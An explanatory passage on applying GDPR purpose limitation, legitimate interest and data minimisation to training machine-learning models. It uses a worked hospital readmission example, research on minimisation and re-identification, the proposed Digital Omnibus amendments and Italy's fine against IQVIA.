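The rule restrains inference because a controller may need a new purpose even if it collects no new data. In an example from Funta and Kohlenz, a shop collects addresses to deliver goods and later uses the same addresses to train a recommendation system that predicts what customers will buy. Similarly, already having treatment records does not entitle the hospital to use them to infer which patients are likely to sue it.

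Purpose limitation gives weaker protection if the original purpose was broad, or if the inference serves that purpose. If Maria gives an insurer her diagnoses so that it can assess her application, using them for that assessment falls within the original purpose. Her protection then has to come from other rules, such as those on automated decisions and health data.

Purpose limitation affects identification only indirectly. It can reduce the number of copies of the data and the number of people with access to them, but it does not make anyone in the data harder to recognise. A patient with a very rare disease has an unusual record whatever the hospital's purpose, and a model can memorise that record even if the hospital uses the model only to arrange follow-up care. An assessor should therefore not accept a well-written purpose as evidence that a model passes the identification tests.

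### Extending the rule to trained models

Once a model is anonymous, the hospital could pass it to an insurer, an employer or a bank without a compatibility test. To close this gap, Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose in *Updating purpose limitation for AI* (2025) that anyone who trains a model should have to define its purpose and use it only for that purpose, even if the model and its training data are anonymous. They are concerned about reuse in areas such as insurance scoring and automated screening of job applicants.

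The proposal builds on Mühlhoff's earlier argument about predictive privacy. It would help Maria, whom the current rule does not protect because the hospital never had her data. If the hospital had declared that its model was for follow-up care, the insurer could not use it, however well the hospital had protected its patients' records.

The GDPR covers only personal data, so a rule for anonymous models would need new legislation. The AI Act might be a more natural place for such a rule, because it covers AI systems whether or not they contain personal data. It already requires the provider of a high-risk system to define an intended purpose, and anyone who repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. These duties make harmful reuse more demanding but do not generally forbid it, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would.

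A strict rule could also prevent useful discoveries. Suppose the hospital learned that its model also predicted which patients were likely to fall at home. Warning those patients would be a new purpose, so the rule would need its own version of the compatibility test to allow it. Enforcement would be difficult too, because once someone publishes a model's parameters, an authority has no practical way of knowing who runs them or why.

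These are good reasons to allow related uses and to focus enforcement on organisations that make important decisions, but weaker reasons to let an insurer do with a model what it could not do with the records behind it. The proposal is most convincing for models built for one task, like the hospital's, and much harder to apply to models built for thousands of tasks.

### General-purpose models

A company that trains a large language model may not know whether people will use it to translate letters, write software or discuss their illnesses. Critics of purpose limitation raised a similar problem before such models existed. Biega and Finck quote Moerel and Prins, who argued in 2016 that the principle "will have to be abandoned" because of developments such as big data. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova argued that big data could reach its potential only if organisations could reuse data repeatedly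 for different purposes.

Biega and Finck defend the rule, arguing that it still limits the risks of processing personal data. In their view, the practical difficulties arise because authorities give too little concrete guidance and enforce the law too weakly, and because computer scientists have not worked out how to measure compliance. Their defence is persuasive for the systems they studied, which recommend products, profile people or make decisions about them. The developer of a recommendation system can describe its purpose precisely. Biega and Finck did not study general-purpose models, which may have no comparable purpose when training starts.

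The EDPB has not solved this problem in its draft guidelines on web scraping. The paragraph on purpose limitation restates the rule and refers readers to the 2024 opinion on AI models. A later paragraph recommends that developers who have not yet decided how people will use a general-purpose model describe the objective of developing it, in particular whether that objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

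That would be very vague as a statement of purpose, given that the Working Party rejected "for commercial purposes" in 2013. But the recommendation is about describing a legitimate interest, which the EDPB distinguishes from a purpose, so the two documents do not strictly contradict each other. Developers still have little guidance on how to state the purpose.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave more specific guidance in 2024, asking developers of general-purpose models to state the type of model and the functions it could technically perform. "A language model that can answer questions, translate and summarise text" would therefore be closer to an acceptable purpose than "developing AI". This requirement is workable, but it rules out very few uses. For example, summarising text includes summarising a medical file for an insurer.

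The rule has more effect when someone uses the model for a particular task. If the hospital adapts a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, it can state a precise purpose for the letters it trains on and for the patient details it enters. The rule gives much less protection to the people whose data was used to train the original model, because almost any later use would fit the developer's stated purpose.

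### Legitimate interest in three steps

Besides a purpose, a controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1). Private AI developers who scrape the web often rely on legitimate interest, because they usually have no contact with the people whose data they collect and so cannot ask for consent. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller must meet three conditions to rely on legitimate interest.

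1. The interest must be legitimate. It has to be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud.
2. The processing must be necessary. It has to serve the interest, and there must be no equally effective but less intrusive way of doing so. A developer that could achieve the same result with synthetic data would have difficulty meeting this condition.
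3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest. This balancing test takes account of how sensitive the data is, what could happen to people and what they could reasonably expect.

People's expectations depend heavily on where they posted their data. The EDPB thinks users can reasonably expect developers to train AI on their posts if the platform is open to everyone, permits scraping and tells users so, but not if it blocks scrapers and tells users that it forbids such training.

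A controller that would fail the balancing test can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and does nothing to protect the data or prevent misuse cannot rely on legitimate interest. The developer of a text model may generally pass the test if it uses only material that people have clearly made public, limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

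A private hospital could argue that it has a legitimate interest in reducing readmissions. It would have to show that it needs real records at the level of detail it plans to use, and that patients' interests do not outweigh its own. The use of health data and the duty of medical confidentiality would weigh heavily against the hospital, although strong safeguards and a direct benefit to patients would help. The hospital would also need an exception under Article 9. A public hospital could not use legitimate interest as the legal basis for its public tasks and would normally rely on public interest instead.

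### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that would write AI training into this part of the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are not yet law.

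Two of the Commission's proposed changes matter most here. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for one organisation just because another organisation could identify the person. The other would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they were concerned about its effect on pseudonymised data. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White also mentions criticism from Lokke Moerel, who had wanted to abandon purpose limitation and now thinks the Commission's proposals on AI training create more problems than they solve.

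The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition of personal data. But Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new Article 25a restores part of the Commission's idea. Under this article, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. If that recipient passed the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. This largely follows the CJEU's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* and *Scania*, so it would probably change little for the hospital and its partner.

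The Council also kept the clause on AI training, now numbered Article 88bis. A company could process personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. A separate exception would cover sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would not cover the hospital, because it collects health data deliberately.

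Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, calls the agreed text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, even when it involves decades-old chats or people who never used the company's services. noyb also says the Council's safeguards add nothing, because the provisions they refer to would apply anyway.

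Cornelißen reads the clause differently. Companies already rely on legitimate interest for AI training, though whether this is legal is disputed, and the balancing test would remain because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). On this reading, the company in the EDPB's voice generator example would still fail the test without safeguards, while on noyb's it might pass simply because it was developing AI. Cornelißen's reading fits the reference to Article 6(1)(f) better, but noyb has a point that a special clause for AI could encourage courts and companies to treat the balance as already settled.

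A legal basis would also not automatically allow a company to reuse an old dataset for a new purpose. Unless the final law says otherwise, a company that collected chats to deliver messages would still have to show that training AI on them was compatible with that purpose.

The member states were divided. Before the vote, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany among the position's supporters. Germany had proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, so its objections were not mainly about privacy. The business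 federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Its two lead negotiators disagree about the aim. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants deregulation so that European technology companies can use more data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft, Ströbele Romero reported. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree and the changes take effect, the hospital has to assess its model under the existing GDPR.

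## Limiting the data used for training

Once the hospital has chosen follow-up care as the purpose of its model, it has to decide which data the model needs. Diagnoses are probably essential and names are useless. Exact birth years and postcode areas are somewhere in between, and the hospital can find out how much they help only by training models with and without them.

### Adequate, relevant and necessary

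*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) explains each of the three checks in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR separately.

Data is adequate if it is good enough for the purpose. A controller may therefore have to collect more data, particularly about groups with few records. If only 40 of the 10,000 patients in the training data are over 95, the model may be too unreliable to use on people of that age.

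Data is relevant if it has some bearing on the purpose. Biega and colleagues suggest that an online shop that asks for dates of birth to recommend products would probably fail this check, unless its recommendations involve astrology. Relevance is a fairly weak limit for machine learning, because almost any attribute correlates slightly with the outcome.

Necessity is a stricter requirement, because the hospital can hardly call personal data necessary if it can get similarly good predictions without it. But the GDPR does not define "similarly good". Suppose exact birth years reduce the model's error rate from 18.1% to 18.0%. The hospital could argue that the best possible model needs them, and a patient could reply that the improvement would not be noticeable on the ward. The hospital should therefore decide, before it sees the results, how large an improvement would justify using more detailed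 data.

### Schrems v Meta

Max Schrems sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over targeted advertising. The CJEU had to decide whether the GDPR limits Meta's use of data collected outside Facebook, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024). The CJEU's ruling in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) also covered data from Facebook itself. Under the data minimisation principle, a social network may not combine and analyse all the data it has obtained about people for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or type.

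The Court also regarded unlimited storage for this purpose as a disproportionate interference with users' rights. *The Data Brief*, a barristers' newsletter from 5 Essex, connects the ruling with an earlier case against "generalised and indiscriminate" collection. The Court did not specify how many years would be acceptable. heise's *ECJ* notes that the GDPR sets no fixed period and that the Court left the final decision in the case to the Austrian Supreme Court.

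The judgment concerns advertising and does not settle how much data a developer may use for training, but it undermines the argument that a controller may use everything it holds because more data might help. If the hospital copied every field of every record since 1990 into its training set, an assessor could reasonably ask why it needed each type of data and why it went back so far. Treatments have changed since 1990, so the oldest records might make the model worse.

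### Ways to use less data

The hospital can limit its training data in several ways. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes horizontal minimisation, which removes people's records, from vertical minimisation, which removes detail from each record. Transformative methods turn the data into another form, such as embeddings or synthetic records.

| Choice | Type | Hospital example | Main weakness |
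|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | Horizontal | Train on 6,000 of the 10,000 patients | Does not protect the 6,000 |
| Fewer attributes | Vertical | Leave out the postcode area | Other attributes may reveal the missing one |
| Coarser values | Vertical | Replace birth year with decade | Rare combinations may remain |
| Synthetic data | Transformative | Train on artificial patients | The generator may memorise real ones |
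| Shorter storage | Outside the three types | Delete the training copy after testing | The model keeps what it has learned |

Fewer attributes can be enough even for a demanding task. Norway's tax authority reported using only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for a system that detects errors in tax returns.

Synthetic data still depends on a generator trained on real records, and according to the survey, generators tend to memorise more when trained on few records. A small hospital, which might find synthetic data most attractive, could therefore get the least protection from it.

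The stage at which data is minimised also matters. The hospital keeps exact birth years because it needs them for treatment, so training on decades protects patients if the training data leaks but doesn't change the hospital's own files. The benefit is greater for someone like Maria, who was never a patient there. If the model accepts only a decade of birth, an insurer that uses it has no reason to ask her for the exact year. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) treats the data needed to build a model and the data needed to use it as separate problems, and a controller should test both.

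### When more data stops helping

Biega and colleagues measured how much data a recommender system needs about its users. They gave the system the complete film-rating histories of 70% of about 2,500 people. For each of the rest, they gave it between one and 100 ratings and used it to predict others.

Limiting the system to seven randomly chosen ratings per person removed 90% of the data available on those people. With the more robust of two algorithms, the system's typical error rose only from 0.818 to 0.843 on a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars.

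This result is less impressive than it looks. Three of the ten possible scores made up 61% of all ratings, so a prediction close to the average was rarely far wrong. Even with a single rating per person, the typical error was only 0.876. And the system could still learn from everyone else's complete histories.

The average also hid large losses for some people, and characteristics such as the number of ratings or the variety of genres did little to explain who was affected. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish between keeping the average quality close to the original and keeping it close for every user. The second standard allows less minimisation but is better for the hospital, because a small change in the average could hide much worse predictions for patients with an uncommon disease.

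To find out how many records a model needs in training, the hospital can plot its error against the number of records. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, use a curve with three phases. With very little data, the model performs poorly. In the second phase, the error falls steadily as the amount of data n grows, following a power law:

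error = a · n^(−b)

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data. In the third phase the curve flattens, and Shanmugam and colleagues argue that a controller would struggle to show that collecting more data is necessary.

One method collects data in batches and retrains the model on samples of different sizes. It then fits a separate power law to each phase of the learning curve and stops collecting data when the slope falls below a threshold chosen by the controller. The fitted curve lets the controller estimate the benefit of the next batch before collecting it.

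Suppose the hospital's model has an error rate of 20.0% with 2,000 patients and 18.5% with 4,000. A single power law fitted to those points predicts 17.1% with 8,000. If the curve is already flattening and the true figure is 18.1%, the hospital would expect an improvement of 1.4 percentage points but get 0.4.

Shanmugam and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in real data. In one test on ratings of local businesses, a rule that used the full results would have stopped collection at 42% of the ratings. Their method stopped at 41%, while a method based on a single power law stopped at 62%.

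The readmission model is small enough for the hospital to retrain many times, but retraining a large language model that often would be very expensive. The method also does not account for privacy. When Shanmugam and colleagues combined it with programs that request the most informative data first, a small number of users supplied much of the data. At the hospital, those might well be the patients with unusual records, who are already the easiest to identify.

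### Coarser values

Reducing the number of patients does not protect those who remain in the dataset, so another approach is to store less about each of them. In *From Principle to Practice*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) propose that an organisation first collect a small, well-protected sample in full detail. The organisation would use this sample to choose broad categories, then collect only those categories from everyone else, both to train the model and to use it. In one of their tests, a sample of 3% of the data was enough.

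They choose the categories with a decision tree, which repeatedly divides people into groups, for example at age 64. An ordinary tree is built to separate people with different outcomes. Theirs also favours groups that are mixed in other respects, such as sex or ancestry, so that knowing someone's group reveals little about those attributes. A setting determines how much weight privacy gets.

In the main example, a model used US census records to predict whether people had a job. The records had 16 attributes with 196 possible values in total, and the method reduced those values to 34. It put everyone aged 20 to 63 into one age group and merged 24 levels of education into about five. Ten of the attributes, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary. The model's error rate rose by only one percentage point.

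The researchers then tried to reconstruct the original values from the coarse records and got 23% of them wrong. Always guessing the most common value would have got 27.5% wrong, so the coarse records helped an attacker only a little.

That figure is an average, and the same study shows why an assessor should not rely on it alone. Predictions made with higher confidence were also more accurate. A few people can also remain unique. Among 223,531 census records, at least 52,000 people shared each combination that occurred when the data had 17 categories. With 33 categories, 44 people were unique, or ten when the method gave privacy more weight.

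The number of categories is also a poor guide to linkage risk. In a test that matched people's occupations with their places of birth, guesses made without the coarse data were right 0.24% of the time. A simple scheme with 30 categories raised this to 0.36%. A scheme with 200 categories raised it only to 0.27%, because its categories were chosen with a strong emphasis on privacy.

An attacker can learn more by combining two versions of the same data. If the hospital lists a patient's birth year as 1940–1949 in one release and 1945–1954 in a later one, anyone who matches the patient's records across the two can tell that the patient was born between 1945 and 1949. The hospital should therefore use the same categories in every release.

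### Why a smaller dataset may be no safer

*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing more data brings a corresponding improvement in privacy. The study's programs could delete different entries for different people, such as one customer's age and another's account balance, as long as the model remained accurate enough.

Deleting more than 81% of the entries in the records of 11,162 bank customers reduced the model's accuracy by two points, and deleting almost 94% reduced it by five. Five runs of the same program, each keeping a quarter of the entries, never had more than about 26% of those entries in common. Many different selections are therefore possible, which gives a controller considerable freedom to choose one that is better for privacy.

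In the re-identification test, the attacker had each person's complete record and ranked the reduced records by how well they matched it. The score was 1 if the right record came first, one half if it came second, and so on. On a set of handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 for most methods even after removing about 80% of the data, because each image had so many pixels that the remaining fifth was usually still distinctive. On the bank data, the re-identification risk fell more in line with the amount of data removed.

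To reconstruct the data, the attacker filled in missing values using correlations learned from similar public data. This still worked to a significant extent on the smallest datasets. Deleting the hospital's diabetes column, for example, removes very little information if the insulin prescriptions remain.

The type of minimisation mattered more than the amount. Deleting records at random reduced both risks roughly in line with the size of the dataset, because an attacker cannot find a deleted record. Deleting attributes did little to reduce the risk of re-identification, because the remaining attributes could still be used to single people out.

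These demanding tests assumed an attacker who already has someone's complete record. That attacker can learn only what else the dataset contains, such as the outcome, and images of handwritten digits are not private. But the researchers saw similar patterns in census data, so the result does not depend on the images alone.

Ganesh and colleagues also tried a simple remedy that first deletes attributes that have many different values or correlate strongly with others. On the digits, this more than halved the re-identification risk at the same accuracy. It did not bring similar benefits on census data about employment, perhaps because the researchers had not tuned it well enough. The hospital should test such a remedy on its own records before relying on it.

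### From birth year to decade

The hospital's records allow 8,000 combinations of sex, birth year and postcode area. Replacing 80 birth years with eight decades leaves 2 × 8 × 50 = 800. If patients are evenly spread, the formula used earlier to count unique records gives

10,000 × (1 − 1/800)^9,999 ≈ 0.04

The expected number of unique patients falls from about 2,865 to 0.04, so there would almost certainly be none.

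Real patients are less evenly spread. In the earlier uneven example, 2,000 patients shared the 6,400 rarest combinations. If grouping by decade merges these into 640, about 88 patients remain unique, down from 1,517. The hospital would still have to deal with each of them, perhaps by merging postcode areas where few patients live.

Diagnoses undo much of the improvement. The table assumes an even spread and 20 equally common main diagnoses.

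| Attributes kept | Combinations | Expected unique patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, birth year, 50 postcode areas | 8,000 | 2,865 |
| Sex, decade, 50 postcode areas | 800 | 0.04 |
| Sex, birth year, 50 postcode areas, diagnosis | 160,000 | 9,394 |
| Sex, decade, 50 postcode areas, diagnosis | 16,000 | 5,353 |
| Sex, decade, 10 larger areas, diagnosis | 3,200 | 439 |

The hospital cannot leave out diagnoses, because the model depends on them. It could merge similar diagnoses, but a patient with a very rare disease may still stand out.

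Grouping ages by decade also leaves room for inference, even if no record is unique. About 12 patients then share each combination of sex, age group and postcode area. If nine of the 12 in Alex's group have heart failure, a neighbour who knows that Alex was a patient can be 75% confident that Alex has it.

### The effect on each risk

Using fewer attributes and coarser values generally reduces identification risk the most. Unique records become rarer, and if the model still memorises a record, an attacker can extract only the coarse version. Training on fewer patients has mixed effects. If the hospital trained on 2,000 patients with exact birth years, it would expect about 1,558 of them to have unique records. That is fewer than in the larger dataset, but the share of patients with unique records would rise from 29% to 78%.

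To reduce linkage risk, the hospital should focus on limiting attributes that outside sources also record. If it groups ages by decade rather than by year, 500 residents share each combination of attributes instead of 50, so an outsider's chance of matching a record to the right resident falls from 2% to 0.2%. For someone who knows that the target is in the data, the chance falls from about 57% to 8%. Coarser ages help less if the hospital keeps exact admission dates, which a colleague or relative might know.

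Shortening users' histories is a weaker defence against linkage. Biega and colleagues calculated how many ratings an attacker would need to know to single out a user. With up to 100 ratings per person, the average was 1.55. Cutting each history to seven random ratings raised it only to 1.89. Keeping the seven most commonly rated films instead raised it to 2.33, because many other people had rated those too. Two or three unusual diagnoses could single out a patient in the same way.

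Storing training data for less time reduces the risk of both identification and linkage, because there is less time in which the data can leak. It does not change what the finished model has memorised.

Inference is the hardest of the three risks to reduce by minimisation. The hospital can leave out an attribute, but others may still reveal it. Grouping values into broad categories can also reveal sensitive information. In an example from the coarsening study by Staab and colleagues, a medical attribute has four values, two of which mean that a patient needs medication. Grouping those two together may not make the model less accurate, but anyone who sees the category will know that the patient needs medication. Pairing each of them with one of the other values would hide this, but would probably reduce accuracy.

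Limiting the training data can make membership inference harder or easier. A patient whose record the hospital leaves out is safe from it, and Ganesh and colleagues found that some forms of minimisation made models leak less about membership. But Staab and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that if a developer uses fewer records and trains for just as long, the model processes each record more often and may memorise more. The hospital should therefore shorten the training as well.

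Differential privacy limits membership inference more reliably than reducing the training data does, but according to the survey, it needs more data to reach the same accuracy as training without it. A hospital that uses differential privacy may therefore have a good argument that it needs the records of all 10,000 patients. Reducing the number of attributes conflicts less with differential privacy, because private training tends to work better without irrelevant ones.

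No form of minimisation will prevent the model from making inferences about Maria from general patterns. The hospital is trying to preserve those patterns because the model would be useless without them.

### Scraped data and large models

A company that trains a language model on web pages cannot examine each attribute as the hospital can. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping expect it to assess what it needs before it starts, and to map the data it intends to collect. They also recommend leaving out:

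- categories it does not need, such as bank transactions or location data, where it can separate them;
- websites that typically contain data about vulnerable people, such as social networks used mainly by minors;
- websites that clearly object to scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid, or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans.

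During and after collection, the company should filter out personal data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. Where feasible, it should also anonymise or pseudonymise real data, or replace it with synthetic data.

Filtering training data by format misses personal details expressed in ordinary words, just as it does in output filters. Excluding whole websites is cruder, but it can keep out a forum post about someone's illness without a program having to recognise the post.

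Critics doubt that a developer can minimise personal data and still build a competitive large model. Such a model needs examples of many languages, subjects and styles, and the developer cannot know in advance which pages will be useful. More generally, Shanmugam and colleagues report that some fear the data minimisation principle would sacrifice considerable social benefit.

According to the EDPB, minimisation prohibits training on personal data that the purpose does not require, but it does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. This distinction makes sense for telephone numbers, which a model hardly needs in order to learn a language. It is harder to apply to biographies, court reports or personal stories, where the personal details help make the text informative. A developer with a purpose as broad as "answering questions" could call almost any of those details relevant.

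The objection is therefore strongest against a strict limit on volume, which the EDPB does not propose. It is a weak reason not to test whether a filtered dataset works as well. A developer could train two small models, one with and one without a category of websites, and compare them before collecting that category at scale. The results might not carry over fully to a much larger model, but they would be better evidence of necessity than a general claim that more data helps.

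### Sensitive data for testing bias

The census model did almost as well without race, so data minimisation would be a reason not to collect it. But without data on race, nobody could directly check whether the model made more mistakes for some racial groups than for others. Removing race does not ensure equal treatment either, because a model can pick up similar information from postcodes or income.

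Data minimisation can itself worsen differences between majority and minority groups. Biega and colleagues point out that a system may serve people in the majority well with little data about each, while people in a minority have to reveal more to get the same quality. Ganesh and colleagues expect minimisation to remove mainly records that resemble many others, which would leave minorities more exposed to privacy risks. Deleting rare records would better protect the patients they describe, but the model would learn less about people like them.

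The adequacy check can help justify collecting sensitive data. If the purpose is to arrange follow-up care for all patients, the hospital needs enough data to know whether the model works for all of them. Suppose it tests 100 returning patients from each of two ethnic groups, and the model identifies 70 in one group and 60 in the other. If the model worked equally well for both groups, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven. With 400 patients in each group and the same percentages, this would happen only about three times in 1,000.

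Adequacy does not remove the ban on using special categories of data, so the hospital would still need an exception. Explicit consent is one possibility, although the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. The AI Act also allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the special categories of data afterwards.

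The hospital can run this test without adding ethnicity to the training data. It can record ethnicity for a separate group of test patients, give access only to the people who compare the error rates, and delete the file afterwards. If the error rates differ, the hospital can first try to correct this by adding ordinary medical records from the group with the higher error rate.

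## Recording the assessment and how authorities have judged it

The hospital could run every test and still break the GDPR if it cannot show what it did. Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies. The EDPB considers that an authority may find a breach of that duty if it cannot confirm from the documents that the controller took effective measures to anonymise a model. An authority can find this breach even if nobody ever extracts anything from the model.

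### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale use of health data is one of the article's examples, so the hospital needs an assessment before it trains the model. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the hospital must consult its data protection authority before it starts processing.

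The impact assessment has to cover both Alex, whose data was used to train the model, and Maria, on whom a doctor later uses it. The record of the anonymisation process covers only what someone could learn about people like Alex. A hospital that kept only this record could document the risk of leaks thoroughly without addressing patients whom the model scores wrongly.

The hospital must still carry out the impact assessment if it expects the finished model to be anonymous, because the duty to document covers training on personal data even when the aim is anonymisation.

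### What authorities ask to see

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lists what an authority should ideally find in a controller's file:

- the impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one;
- any advice from the data protection officer, who monitors the organisation's compliance;
- the design measures that make identification less likely, with details for each source of training data and a threat model, which describes who might attack and how;
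- the measures at every later stage that kept personal data out of the model or checked that it contained none;
- evidence that the model resists attacks, including who tested it, when, how and how extensively, and the results;
- what the controller told the model's users and the people in the data about the remaining risks.

The EDPB's examples of attacks to test against include membership and attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the reproduction of training data. Neither these examples nor the NIST taxonomy includes linkage.

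Authorities may also look at code reviews and audits to check that engineers built the model as planned. This matters particularly for private training, because if a programming error left out the step that limits each patient's influence, the epsilon in the hospital's file would be invalid.

The EDPB's list also includes the ratio of training data to parameters. A simple formula with 60 parameters, trained on 9,000 patients, has 150 patients per parameter. A neural network with 900,000 parameters, trained on the same patients, has 100 parameters per patient and far more capacity to memorise. But the ratio is only a warning sign, because even the simple formula may reveal whether a patient returned if it has a parameter for a disease that only that patient has.

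### If the training was unlawful

If an authority finds that the hospital had no valid exception from the ban on using health data, it could fine the hospital, temporarily restrict the processing or order the hospital to erase the records it used unlawfully. If erasing only those records is impossible, the authority could order the hospital to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would be enough. The hospital can retrain its small model cheaply, so it would have difficulty arguing that losing the current version is too great a burden, though the developer of a large language model would have a better argument.

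The effect on later use depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

| EDPB scenario | Later user | Personal data in the model | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | Yes | May make later use unlawful, depending on the case |
| 2 | Another controller | Yes | Depends partly on what that controller checked |
| 3 | Either | No | Should not affect later use |

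In the first scenario, an order to erase the data would also stop the hospital from using the data that remains in the model. Without such an order, the unlawful training would still count against the hospital if it relied on legitimate interest for the later use.

In the second case, a partner hospital that takes over the model has to check its origins. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the patients in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. An authority can take this declaration into account, but the partner should not rely on it alone.

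The third scenario creates an awkward incentive, because a developer could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and leave later users unaffected. The EDPB limits this somewhat, since authorities can still act against the original training and a bare claim of anonymity is not enough. It is less clear that an authority could order deletion of a model that contains no personal data, because the GDPR does not cover such a model. National law may be stricter, and the EDPB mentions an Italian provision that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

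### The hospital's completed file

The hospital's first model failed because it had memorised part of the record of a patient with a very rare disease. The hospital then replaced birth years with decades, merged its 50 postcode areas into ten and set aside 1,000 patients for testing. It trained a new model on the other 9,000 with an epsilon of 1. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Decision | What would reopen it |
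|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Follow-up care after discharge | No other use | A request from an insurer or other new user |
| Data needed | Coarser ages and areas add 0.2 points to the error rate; the limit set in advance was 0.5 | Use the coarser values | A proposal to add an attribute |
| Identification | 439 of 10,000 rows in the table are unique | Treat the table as personal data; delete the training copy after testing | A plan to share the table |
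| Linkage | A colleague who knows a patient's main diagnosis finds the right row 31% of the time | Keep the table internal; round all risk scores | A new outside source, such as a leaked insurance file |
| Membership inference | The best attack flags 1.4% of training patients at 1% false positives | Let a partner query the model | A stronger attack, or more detailed scores |
| 50 most unusual patients | Removing each one changes the model no more than chance does | Keep their records | Retraining with new patients |
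| Use on new patients | The model finds 68 of 100 returning patients in one ethnic group and 65 of 100 in another | Nurses decide on each visit; repeat with 400 per group | A larger gap, or nurses who almost always follow the score |
| Anonymity | Anonymous for the partner; treated as personal data at the hospital | Do not publish the parameters | A leak of the parameter file, or 12 months |

The 31% is the measure of correctness used earlier. About 3,060 of the 3,200 possible combinations of sex, decade, area and diagnosis contain at least one patient, and 3,060 out of 10,000 is about 31%.

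The file should also keep the results for the failed model, as evidence that the hospital's tests can detect a leak. The last column matters because most of these decisions depend on circumstances that could change even if the model stays the same. The EDPB sets no interval for reassessment, so the hospital chose the 12 months itself.

### IQVIA's patient codes

IQVIA, a health data company, ran an Italian database on about a million patients of 800 family doctors and used it for studies, including some for pharmaceutical companies. According to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026), the company paid for an add-on that extracted the records from the doctors' practice software, and in return the doctors received the software free of charge. A code replaced each patient's name, and IQVIA considered the records anonymous.

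Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, disagreed on 23 September 2026 and fined the company €7 million. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the main problem was that each patient kept the same code over time. Combined with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data, the code made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means.

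A rough calculation shows why a fixed code matters so much. If a million patients are spread evenly over two sexes and 80 birth years, 6,250 people share each combination. Suppose a fifth of patients see their doctor in any given month. Someone who knows one month in which a patient went still has 1,250 candidates, but someone who knows five such months has only

6,250 / 5^5 = 2

Real visits are less independent than this because ill people go more often. But without a fixed code, each visit would be a separate entry, and nobody could combine the five months.

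*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) recounts how IQVIA's defences failed. IQVIA pointed out that the code was a meaningless string. The Garante replied that making an identifier unreadable does not make the record behind it less unique. IQVIA also had an assessment based on k-anonymity with a final risk value of 3, which it called low. The Garante objected that k-anonymity works on only some of the attributes, so a patient may still stand out on the others.

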